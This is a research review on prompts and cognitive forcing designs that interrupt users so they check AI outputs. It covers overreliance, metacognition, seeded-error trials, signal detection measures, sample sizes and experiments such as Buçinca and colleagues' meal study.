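# Prompts that interrupt people to make them check AI outputs

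## What an interrupting prompt is, and why people stop checking AI outputs

An interrupting prompt is a message or required step that stops a person's work with an AI tool and asks them to think or check before continuing. It may be a question about the output, a delay before the accept button works, or a box where users write their own answer before they see the AI's. Designers add these steps because people accept wrong AI outputs that they know enough to catch. Most of this report covers the evidence on whether the steps help.

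An analyst might have to accept or reject each of 100 AI-written summaries of supplier contracts before it goes into a database. Twenty of them contain a wrong fact, such as a notice period of 30 days where the contract has 90. These read just as well as the 80 correct ones, and she accepts most of the summaries at a glance.

When she accepts a summary with a wrong fact in it, that is overreliance. When she rejects a correct summary, that is underreliance, and somebody has to rewrite a text that had nothing wrong with it. The same person can make both errors, and even the same trait can cause both. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people a logical reasoning task with AI advice and found that those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice too little. An analyst who is too sure of her own reading of contracts might reject good summaries,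 but she will also accept bad ones if she is too sure that a quick skim counts as a check. A prompt that only makes her more suspicious may replace overreliance with underreliance.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists call the ability at stake metacognition, which means monitoring and directing one's own thinking. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig et al., 2024) traces the concept to the developmental psychologist John Flavell, who popularised it in the late 1970s, and to later work by Nelson and Narens, who separated basic processes such as perceiving, remembering and deciding from the processes that supervise them.

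*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) divides metacognition into monitoring and control. Monitoring is assessing one's own mental state, such as how confident or ready to act one is. Control is deciding whether to search further, verify, change strategy or go ahead. For someone who reviews AI outputs, monitoring means keeping track of whether the output is right and whether their own judgement of it is right, and control means acting on what they notice.

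In the analyst's case, monitoring is realising, when she reads "30 days' notice", that she does not know whether this is true because she has never seen the clause. Control is opening the contract and finding the clause. Either can fail on its own. She may feel no doubt, and so have no reason to open the contract. Or she may feel doubt at ten to six, with forty summaries left, and press accept anyway. These failures call for different remedies. Asking how sure she is might help if she has not noticed her doubt, but it does little if she has noticed it and is in a hurry. In that case, she needs a quicker route to the clause, or a tool that will not let her go on until she has looked at it.

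### Why fluent and mostly correct output goes unchecked

Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, draw on earlier research to point out that few people keep track of how well they understand something until they run into difficulty or somebody, such as a teacher, asks them to reflect. For example, a reader slows down and looks again when a sentence doesn't make sense or a figure clashes with the one above it.

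AI-written text sets off this alarm less often. Its sentences are grammatical and its figures are neatly presented, even when the figures are wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally trigger monitoring, and how users, especially novices, then accept answers they might otherwise have checked. A clumsy paragraph in a human colleague's draft often marks a place where the colleague did not understand the contract. The analyst has probably learned to look for such paragraphs, but the AI's summaries don't contain any.

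Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information, and they unintentionally use it as a clue to truth. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged an answer more likely to be correct because it appeared sooner after the problem. In other work, faster online search results made people more confident that they would later remember what they had found, though speed has no evident bearing on memory. Length seems to have a similar effect. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model raised people's confidence in its answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

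People also stop checking because the output is usually right. Suppose it takes six minutes to check one summary against its contract. Checking all 100 takes ten hours, and eight of those hours are spent on summaries with no errors. Skimming seems to work, because even an analyst who accepted every summary unread would be right 80 times out of 100. Since a wrong notice period causes no trouble until someone tries to end the contract, she would seldom hear about the other 20 and would come to see checking as a waste of time.

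In research that Tankelevitch and colleagues describe, people also lowered their standards as they spent longer on a reasoning problem, settling for answers they felt less sure of even when they could reply "I don't know". There is weaker evidence of something similar in office work. Koch summarises a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, who reported on 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities engaged more actively with the output. These are correlations in self-reported data, so they don't show whether trust reduces the effort.

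### Better scores without better self-knowledge

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell whether they got something right with an AI's help. In their first study, 246 people in the United States each solved 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message per problem. They rated their confidence on a 100-step scale after each answer, and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved.

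The AI users solved 13.0 problems on average. In an earlier study, 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. But the AI users thought they had solved 16.5, an overestimate of about 3.5 problems (the paper rounds it to four).

Participants' confidence in individual answers matters more for designing a prompt, because the analyst has to decide whether to check each summary. Their confidence averaged 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to which summaries need a second look.

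ChatGPT alone scored 13.65 on these problems, slightly more than the people using it, so on average the participants did not catch its errors more often than they spoiled its correct answers. Asked how they had used the chatbot, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, typically by copying in the question and taking the answer. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press article on the research, adds that most users rarely sent more than one message per question. That may be a little strong, since the first study's log contains 11,944 messages for 4,920 problems, or about 2.4 each. Perhaps a minority of users sent many messages and raised the average.

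The second study by Fernandes and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the AI made people overconfident, though Forshaw, in *The Metacognition Paradox*, interprets the earlier result as a net loss of metacognitive accuracy. The researchers split a new sample into 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without, and promised both groups extra money for accurate estimates of their own scores.

| Second study | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
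|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Chance that a right answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 62% | 61% |

The two groups overestimated themselves by about the same amount. The first study had found roughly twice as much bias in AI users, but only when it compared them with an older sample that other researchers had recruited for another project. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the AI raised people's scores and left them as poor at judging their own performance as before. Offering a bonus did not visibly help either, although it was only 50 pence. In both studies, participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores somewhat more, with a correlation of about 0.2.

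Whether people overestimate their performance when using AI evidently varies with the task and with what they have to estimate. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports diagnostic decision tasks in which the AI took over part of the remembering or the judging, and the people without help had the closest match between confidence and accuracy. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), however, 704 people predicted their scores on a final test and guessed too low, by between half a point and one point, with no significant difference between those who had worked with an AI and those who had not. The case for interrupting prompts requires only that people miss many errors when they rely on their own sense that an output looks fine. The confidence ratings in Fernandes and colleagues' work support that for the one kind of task they tested, with a 2024 model that got about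 a third of the problems wrong.

### What working with generative AI demands

AI users need metacognition for more than checking outputs. Tankelevitch and colleagues compare the user to a manager who delegates to a team. Managers have to know what they want, split it into tasks they can explain, judge the results, and decide which work to delegate at all. The analyst likewise must realise that she cares about notice periods and liability caps before she can ask for them. She must know how far to trust her own judgement of a summary. She must also decide whether to give the AI contracts of this kind, which requires an honest view of how well she would do the job by hand.

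The authors give several reasons why judging the output is so hard. Generative AI produces whole documents where older systems offered a single recommendation, so there is more to check. It produces them quickly and with little effort from the user, which the authors suspect inflates people's confidence in the output and in their own ability to evaluate it. Its mistakes are often ones no human would make, so an expert who relies on her sense of where errors usually occur may check the wrong paragraph. Much of what it writes also has no answer key, so users never find out how good their judgements were. The analyst can find out, because the contract settles whether a summary is right.

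This framework draws on psychology and early user studies, and it does not test the claims. The authors say that research measuring and manipulating users' self-confidence with generative AI was missing when they wrote. Much of their evidence on reliance comes from older systems that classify or recommend. They also cite a study of novice programmers that found no overreliance.

They propose two kinds of remedy. One is to lower the demand, for instance by making the output easier to inspect. A summary that links every figure to its clause would cut the analyst's six minutes to a few seconds. The other, which includes interrupting prompts, is to support the user's own metacognition. A designer can use both, and a prompt to check the clause will surely work better when the clause is one click away.

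### Kinds of prompt

"Prompt" usually means the text that a person types to a model. In this report, it means a message from the tool to the person. *Position* (2026) argues for giving AI systems metacognition of their own, but that is separate work, since the prompts discussed here don't change the model.

A reflection prompt asks users about their own reasoning, confidence or assumptions. For example, before showing the analyst a summary, the tool might ask what notice period she would expect in a contract of this type. Forshaw recommends asking such questions before the AI answers, because users then have their own view to compare with the answer. A check prompt asks the analyst to verify the output: "Find the notice period in the contract and confirm that it matches the summary." To answer honestly, she has to open the contract, which a reflection prompt doesn't require.

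Approval prompts are common in AI tools that take actions. For example, an analyst might see the message "Save these 12 summaries to the client database? Allow or refuse." This stops the work and lets her prevent a mistake, but it does not itself require her to think about anything, and she can press "allow" without paying attention. A standing disclaimer, such as a line under the text box saying that AI can make mistakes, does not stop her, so it is not an interrupting prompt, although companies may offer it as if it did the same job. People also respond less to any message that looks the same every time, because repetition weakens their response, an effect called habituation.

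Cognitive forcing designs do more than ask people to check. They make people think at the moment of decision, for example by making them wait or give their own answer before the AI's answer appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs on AI-assisted decisions in a 2021 experiment, but the idea came earlier, from medicine. In the early 2000s, the emergency physician Pat Croskerry wrote about cognitive forcing strategies, habits that could help doctors notice when they were settling on a diagnosis too soon. In a similar strategy, the diagnostic time-out, the doctor stops before committing to a diagnosis and asks what else could explain the findings.

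Reflection prompts have a longer history in education, where teachers ask pupils to explain how they reached an answer or what they still do not understand. Forshaw cites research showing that learners rarely do this unprompted. Both traditions need some adjustment to suit the analyst. The doctor in a time-out can retrace the steps that led to her own conclusion, but the analyst has only a finished text. A teacher's prompt succeeds if the pupil understands more next month, whereas the analyst's prompt fails if the wrong notice period still ends up in the database, even if she learns something about contracts.

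## How to measure whether a prompt helps people catch errors

A company can quickly confirm that its review tool shows a check prompt, but it needs an experiment to find out whether the prompt helps people catch more errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the same choice under the European AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers know people tend to overtrust AI and that there is a stop button. Or the auditor could test whether reviewers detect wrong outputs. The checklist takes little effort but may lead the auditor to approve oversight that doesn't work. The test needs people who know how to run studies, and its result may not apply to another workplace.

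The basic test is a seeded-error trial. A seeded error is a known mistake that researchers place in the AI's output to see whether people catch it. For the contract summaries, the trial would go like this:

1. Take summaries that somebody has already checked against the contracts. Plant a wrong fact in some and leave the rest correct.
2. Assign analysts at random to work with the prompt or without it, on the same summaries.
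3. Count the planted errors that each group catches and the correct summaries that each group rejects.
4. Repeat the count later in the session and again some days later, with new summaries.

Researchers need to plant errors in the AI's outputs to know how many there were to catch. If an analyst reports five unplanted errors one month and ten the next, she may have become more careful, or the AI may have made more errors. Researchers also need to assign the check prompt at random, because people who choose to switch it on are probably more careful to begin with.

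*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 214 people. Each person reviewed five AI-generated plans for writing tasks, along with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans had one planted error each (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps). One group just pressed "Proceed". The other groups first answered a question about what the AI had assumed, a question about what would happen if a key step failed, or both. The researchers then coded whether each person's written feedback identified the planted error, or reported an error in a plan that had none.

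Reading reviewers' feedback takes longer than counting their rejections, but it helps show whether they caught the error, since a suspicious reviewer can reject a wrong output without noticing what is wrong with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, separately records "right-reason hits", where the rejection names the criterion that the recommendation violated. If a summary gives the wrong notice period and an analyst rejects it because she dislikes the layout, she should get no credit for catching the error.

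Dropouts can also distort the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants in rotation, which should produce equal groups, but 60 people finished without a prompt and only 45 with the question about assumptions. If impatient people had left the prompted group, those who stayed would look careful regardless of the prompt's effect. Tedium probably doesn't explain the gap, since 59 people finished in the group that got both questions. Still, a trial should report how many people started in each group.

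### Why overall accuracy can hide the effect

Suppose large groups of analysts review the same 100 summaries, 20 of them wrong and 80 correct. Without a prompt, the average analyst catches 6 errors and rejects 4 correct summaries. She makes 82 right decisions (6 rejections and 76 acceptances), so her accuracy is 82%.

If another group gets a prompt that doubles the number of errors caught to 12 and leaves the 4 false alarms unchanged, accuracy rises only to 88%. The rise is smaller when the AI makes fewer errors. With 5 wrong summaries in 100, raising the share of errors caught from 30% to 60% would add 1.5 percentage points, because nearly all of the score comes from accepting correct summaries.

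Accuracy may even stay the same. If the analysts catch 12 errors but reject 10 correct summaries, they again make 82 right decisions out of 100. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the prompt had no effect.

A trial should therefore report two rates. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that people flag as wrong. Without a prompt, it is 6 out of 20 here, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they also flag, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends directly on how many errors the AI makes.

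### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

A higher detection rate alone doesn't show that a prompt works, because an analyst who rejected every summary would catch all 20 errors. The table compares two prompts that both raise detection to 60%.

| | No prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries caught (of 20) | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct summaries rejected (of 80) | 4 | 20 | 4 |
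| Overall accuracy | 82% | 72% | 88% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.12 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| Criterion, c | 1.08 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can distinguish two kinds of thing from how readily they report one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an overseer who gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in.

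Suppose every summary leaves the analyst with some doubt. Wrong summaries leave her with more doubt on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She rejects a summary when her doubt passes a threshold. A prompt can lower that threshold, so that she rejects more summaries, both correct and wrong, or it can help her see a difference between correct and wrong summaries that she was missing.

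The formulas are:

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(30%) is the point with 30% of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. In most spreadsheets, the function NORM.S.INV does the conversion.

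Converting to z is useful because a change of ten percentage points can be small or large. A rise from 50% to 60% increases z by 0.25, while a rise from 5% to 15%, which triples the rate, increases it by 0.61.

Without a prompt, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d' is −0.52 + 1.64, or 1.12. This is the distance between the average doubt that wrong summaries cause and the average doubt that correct ones cause. A d' of 0 would mean the analysts could not tell wrong summaries from correct ones. The criterion c is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the two averages. Here c is 1.08, well above zero, so the analysts are reluctant to reject.

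With prompt A, d' falls to 0.93 and c drops to 0.21, so the analysts have become more suspicious but no better at telling wrong summaries from correct ones. They caught 12 errors and raised 20 false alarms. If they had kept their original d' of 1.12 and lowered their threshold until they caught 12 errors, they would have raised only about 15. Prompt B raises d' to 1.90, so the analysts tell the two kinds of summary apart better. Its c is also lower than without a prompt, even though the false alarms haven't changed, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the average doubt caused by correct summaries and by wrong ones. That midpoint rises when wrong summaries cause more doubt.

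Prompt A might still be worth having. It helps people catch 6 more errors but leads to 16 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes six minutes to check, that is 96 minutes of extra work, or 16 minutes for each additional error caught. A company that once paid for an extra year of a contract because of a wrong notice period might gladly accept that. But it might get much the same result by telling its analysts to reject anything they're unsure about.

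A reviewer can also have a high d' and still reject too many correct outputs to be useful. *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates its terms with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false alarm rate. These rates give a d' of about 2.1, higher than prompt B's, but a reviewer with them would reject 46 of the analyst's 80 correct summaries. The hit rate and false alarm rate should always be reported with d'.

Readers who compare studies also have to check how each one defines a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. It calculates both rates only from cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. If a hit instead means rejecting incorrect advice and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice, d' stays the same but the sign of c reverses. Leaving out the cases where the person and the AI agreed can change both d' and c.

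d' can't be calculated when somebody rejects no correct summaries, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, and this happens often in small trials. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in its analysis of whether people can recognise AI teammates. No false alarms in 80 then becomes 0.5 in 81, or 0.6%. This works tolerably with 80 summaries, but with only one seeded error per person, the corrected detection rate can only be 25% or 75%. An individual's d' then means very little, so researchers should calculate it for the whole group.

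### How many people the trial needs

The numbers in the table would be weak evidence if they came from one analyst. Someone who catches 6 of 20 errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and someone who catches 12 could have a rate from about 36% to 81%. These ranges overlap, so the difference might be luck.

The simplest trial gives each person a batch with one seeded error and asks whether they caught it. Say that 30% catch it without a prompt, and the designer would consider the prompt worthwhile if it raised this to 45%. The number of people needed in each group is

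n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, at which a useless prompt would produce a significant difference in only one trial out of 20. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that if the prompt really raises detection to 45%, four trials out of five will show a significant difference. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the effect.

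Halving the size of an improvement roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 60% takes about 40 people per group, but detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370. A trial with 40 people per group that finds "no significant effect" could therefore easily have missed a smaller improvement.

Giving each person several errors to catch reduces the number of people the trial needs, but not proportionally, because a careless analyst tends to miss all of them. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the required number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of errors per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With 20 errors each and a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, the factor is 4.8. Each group then needs about 770 observations instead of 160, but 39 people can provide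 them.

Repeated observations also require a more complicated statistical model, in which mistakes are easy to overlook. Ghosh and colleagues report that the group that got the question about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but in their model the same group has the lowest accuracy, and its odds of giving accurate feedback are less than half those of the group without a prompt. The difference between tasks is also reversed. In the raw results people did worse on plans with planted errors, but in the model they did better on them. Coding the outcome backwards in the model would explain both reversals, though this is a guess. A plain table of errors caught and false alarms for each group helps readers spot such problems.

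### What reading time, opened sources and self-reports can show

The time a user spends on a page doesn't reliably show whether she is checking it for errors. Designers are tempted to use this measure because seeded-error trials are expensive and most review tools already log time per page. But if the analyst spends 40 seconds on a summary instead of 10, she may be comparing it with the contract, or she may be confused or answering a text message.

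Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave planted misinformation. In a trip-planning task, people who kept more of the false information typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept less did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they pasted. People who started by reading the task carefully also tended to keep less of it. In a quiz task, however, a cluster of nine people paused for a long time and typed and deleted text in the chat window, but still adopted the chatbot's wrong answer. Anyone who counted their pauses as reflection would have rated them as careful.

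These are correlations. People may read the instructions first because they are already careful, so a prompt that forces everyone else to scroll through the instructions won't necessarily change what those people do next. In two of the three tasks, Liu and colleagues scored overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the person's final text, so someone who wrote a very short itinerary would score well without noticing any errors. The score also doesn't count correct information that people threw out, so it can't distinguish prompt A from prompt B.

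Whether people opened the source is better evidence. An analyst who never opened the contract can't have compared the clause, unless she remembers it. Opening it doesn't prove that she found the right clause, but combined with the detection rate, it helps show where the problem is. Gaube and colleagues write that overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If a check prompt doubles the number of contracts opened and detection stays at 30%, the analysts are looking but either can't find the clause or misread it. If they open no more contracts than before, they are probably dismissing the prompt.

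Confidence ratings can show whether people know which of their decisions are likely to be wrong. If they do, their ratings should be lower for wrong decisions than for right ones, but in the studies by Fernandes and colleagues the ratings barely differed. Lower average confidence after a prompt doesn't show that the prompt worked, because people may just feel less sure about everything. Asking for a rating also prompts people to reflect, so researchers should ask both groups for it, and only after they accept or reject the output. Otherwise, the control group would also be prompted to reflect before deciding.

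People's own accounts of how critically they think are the weakest of these measures. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Many said they check AI output, for instance by comparing it with other online resources, but a survey can't measure how many mistakes they catch. In Ghosh and colleagues' trial, participants found the question about a failing step more helpful than the one about assumptions, but those who answered the failing-step question had the highest rate of overreliance of all four groups. Self-reports are still the obvious way to learn whether a prompt annoys people enough to make them look for a way to turn it off.

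### How to test whether the effect wears off

A prompt may work on the first ten summaries and do nothing by the hundredth. A trial can't detect this decline if the seeded error is in summary 5 for every analyst. The error should appear at a random point in each analyst's session, so that some see it near the beginning and others in the middle or at the end.

The comparison with the unprompted group has to continue for the whole test. For example, detection might be 30% without the prompt and 45% with it early in the session, then 20% and 35% late in the session. Both groups have become tired, but the prompt still adds 15 points. If the late figures were 20% and 22%, the prompt would have almost stopped working. Tracking only the prompted analysts' decline from 45% wouldn't show how much of it came from tiredness and how much from the prompt losing its effect.

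Ghosh and colleagues' trial can't show whether the prompt loses its effect over successive tasks, because all participants did the five tasks in the same order and the errors in the second, fourth and fifth tasks were of different types. If people missed more errors at the end, the prompt might have lost its effect, or irrelevant extra steps might be harder to spot than a wrong step. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order of their tasks across 12 sequences.

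One long session shows little about a tool that people use every day. The analysts should return after several days, and preferably again after some weeks, to check new summaries each time. Between tests, they should keep using the prompt as often as they would in their normal job, so that the second test doesn't follow a rest from it. Even a night's break might restore some of the prompt's effect, so each later session should again have errors both early and late. The researchers should not tell anyone which errors they planted until the last session is over.

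The result is much easier to interpret with a third group of analysts, who work without the prompt until the last session. If the prompt helps them but no longer helps the analysts who have seen it every day, repetition is probably the cause. If it helps neither group, something else may have changed, such as the difficulty of the contracts.

A change in a prompt's effect is harder to detect than the effect itself. Suppose a prompt raises detection from 30% to 45% at the first test but has no effect at the second. To detect this loss, a trial with one error per person and different people at each test needs about 306 people per group at each test, nearly twice the 160 needed to detect the original effect. If the effect only halves, the trial needs about 1,260. Testing the same people twice reduces these numbers, and the reduction is larger when each person's results are more consistent. Most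 trials are too small to rule out a substantial loss, so "no significant decline" is not good evidence that the effect lasted.

### How the test changes what people do

Planting errors makes the AI look worse than it is. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with an AI tool and set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. A trial that adds 20 wrong summaries to a batch that already has 20 may make analysts trust the AI less than they would at work.

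The share of errors also affects how people search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. These changes mostly reflect a shift in the criterion (c). *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, found that the share of fakes changed c but had no detectable effect on sensitivity (d'). *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found lower sensitivity when targets were rarer, but the change was very small compared with the shift in criterion.

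If the same holds for reading summaries, the detection rate from a trial in which half the outputs are wrong will overestimate detection in a workplace where 2% are wrong, while d' should carry over better. The safest choice is to seed errors at about the rate the AI makes them. For a good AI, that means one error among many correct outputs, which requires the larger number of participants.

The type of error matters too. A changed number is easy to plant and score, but AI summaries also leave things out. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. A prompt that helps analysts find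 wrong notice periods may not help them notice a missing liability cap. The best errors to plant are probably real ones that the same AI made in earlier summaries.

Participants' knowledge that they are being tested can also bias the results in either direction. Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for good feedback, and Liu and colleagues warned participants that they might lose some of their pay if they did not take the task seriously. An analyst about to leave work on a Friday has no such reason to look closely. If the incentive makes even the unprompted group check carefully, the prompt has less left to improve and will seem less effective than it is. If it makes people respond thoughtfully to a prompt they would dismiss at work, the prompt will seem more effective than it is.

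Instructions can have similar effects. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two experiments in which people validated information that an AI had extracted, a task close to the analyst's job. What the researchers told participants beforehand changed how well they detected errors, so both groups should get the same instructions. In a workplace, this includes telling the analysts that some summaries may contain test errors. Somebody also has to remove those errors before they reach the database. Some employers seed errors on purpose to keep reviewers alert, so the test errors in a long trial may themselves raise detection in both groups.

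An audit of ordinary work avoids most of these problems. The company gives the prompt to a random half of its analysts, plants no errors, and later checks a random sample of the summaries they accepted against the contracts. In the worked example, 14 of the 90 summaries accepted without a prompt are wrong, or 16%. With prompt B, 8 of 84 are wrong, or 10%. To detect this difference with 80% power, the company would have to check about 470 accepted summaries from each group. At six minutes each, that would take 47 hours per group.

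## What experiments show about interrupting users of AI

Much of the research on interrupting AI users builds on *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). In its experiment, people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove and then its replacement, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI helped them, and it was right about the ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

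A careful person could catch the AI's errors by comparing its explanation with the picture of the meal. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the picture, so it suggested removing the ingredient with the second most carbohydrates, which had few. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice, was missing from the list. It also gave four possible replacements, with figures for carbohydrates saved and similarity of flavour.

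Earlier studies had found that explanations like this don't stop people from following wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people seldom study each explanation, because that takes effort, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. They tested three cognitive forcing designs to make people look more closely:

- On demand: the AI's suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
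- Update: the participant answered without the AI, then saw its suggestion and explanation and could change the answer.
- Wait: a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Later papers sometimes describe these designs wrongly. Ghosh and colleagues write that users had to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, write that users had to choose between viewing the suggestion and viewing the AI's confidence. No group did either. The experiment is evidence about delaying advice and having users answer first, but only indirect evidence about prompts that ask a question.

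Two comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Another group worked without AI. The analysis covers 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. The AI was wrong on three questions per block.

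| | No AI | Explanations alone | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI's choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

### Better on wrong advice, no better overall

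When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design followed it less and found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people without one. But forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. People who never saw the AI's advice did much better, getting 49% of the same questions right.

The evidence is weaker for the whole decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. Forcing raised the share of right decisions from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong. But the share that followed the AI completely fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

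Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to performance, partly because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of them. Another reason seems to be that people with a forcing design rejected more good advice. The paper doesn't report how often people found the ingredient when the AI was right, but the averages in the table imply about 72% with explanations alone and 67% with forcing. In 100 questions, forcing would then add about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right. These figures are approximate, and the loss may be due to chance.

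The same estimates suggest that forcing made people somewhat better at telling wrong advice from right, not just more suspicious. Rejections of wrong advice rose by 16 percentage points and rejections of right advice by about five. The corresponding d' rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, though both values are low. Someone who followed the AI every time would have found the right ingredient on 75% of the questions, more than any group managed.

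The result may not hold for other work, because the participants were worse at the task than the AI. A design that made them rely more on their own judgement could therefore do little good except where the AI was wrong. By contrast, an analyst who opens the contract and reads the notice clause will nearly always get the notice period right, so a prompt that makes her do that should improve her overall accuracy as well.

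The experiment can't show which of the three designs is best. Buçinca and colleagues pooled them for the main comparison and found no significant differences among them. The designs may also work for different reasons. In the on-demand design, people could do better when the AI was wrong just by not asking for its advice, without examining its reasoning.

The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because, on more than 55% of the questions, they chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. This is a reasonable way to remove people who click at random for money. But a workplace prompt has to work on people who are barely looking, and the experiment provides less evidence about them.

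### Withholding part of the explanation

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, studied partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues describe this kind of design as leaving out some of the AI's reasoning so that users have to interpret the explanation or work out the missing part. When a tool only makes users wait, they can spend the time however they like.

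For the contract summaries, a full explanation might read "Notice period: 30 days, from clause 14." A partial one might cite clause 14 and leave the number blank, so the analyst has to read the clause, where she will find that the period is 90 days. If the tool instead showed the number and hid the clause reference, checking would be harder because she would have little except the AI's answer.

Ghosh and colleagues report that partial explanations and contrastive explanations (which say why the AI chose one option over another) have reduced overreliance. In some cases, these designs also helped people learn over the longer term without lowering their immediate accuracy. This is encouraging, but the summary combines the two kinds of design. Avoiding a loss of accuracy is also a smaller achievement than improving it, and in the meal experiment overreliance fell while overall performance stayed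 the same.

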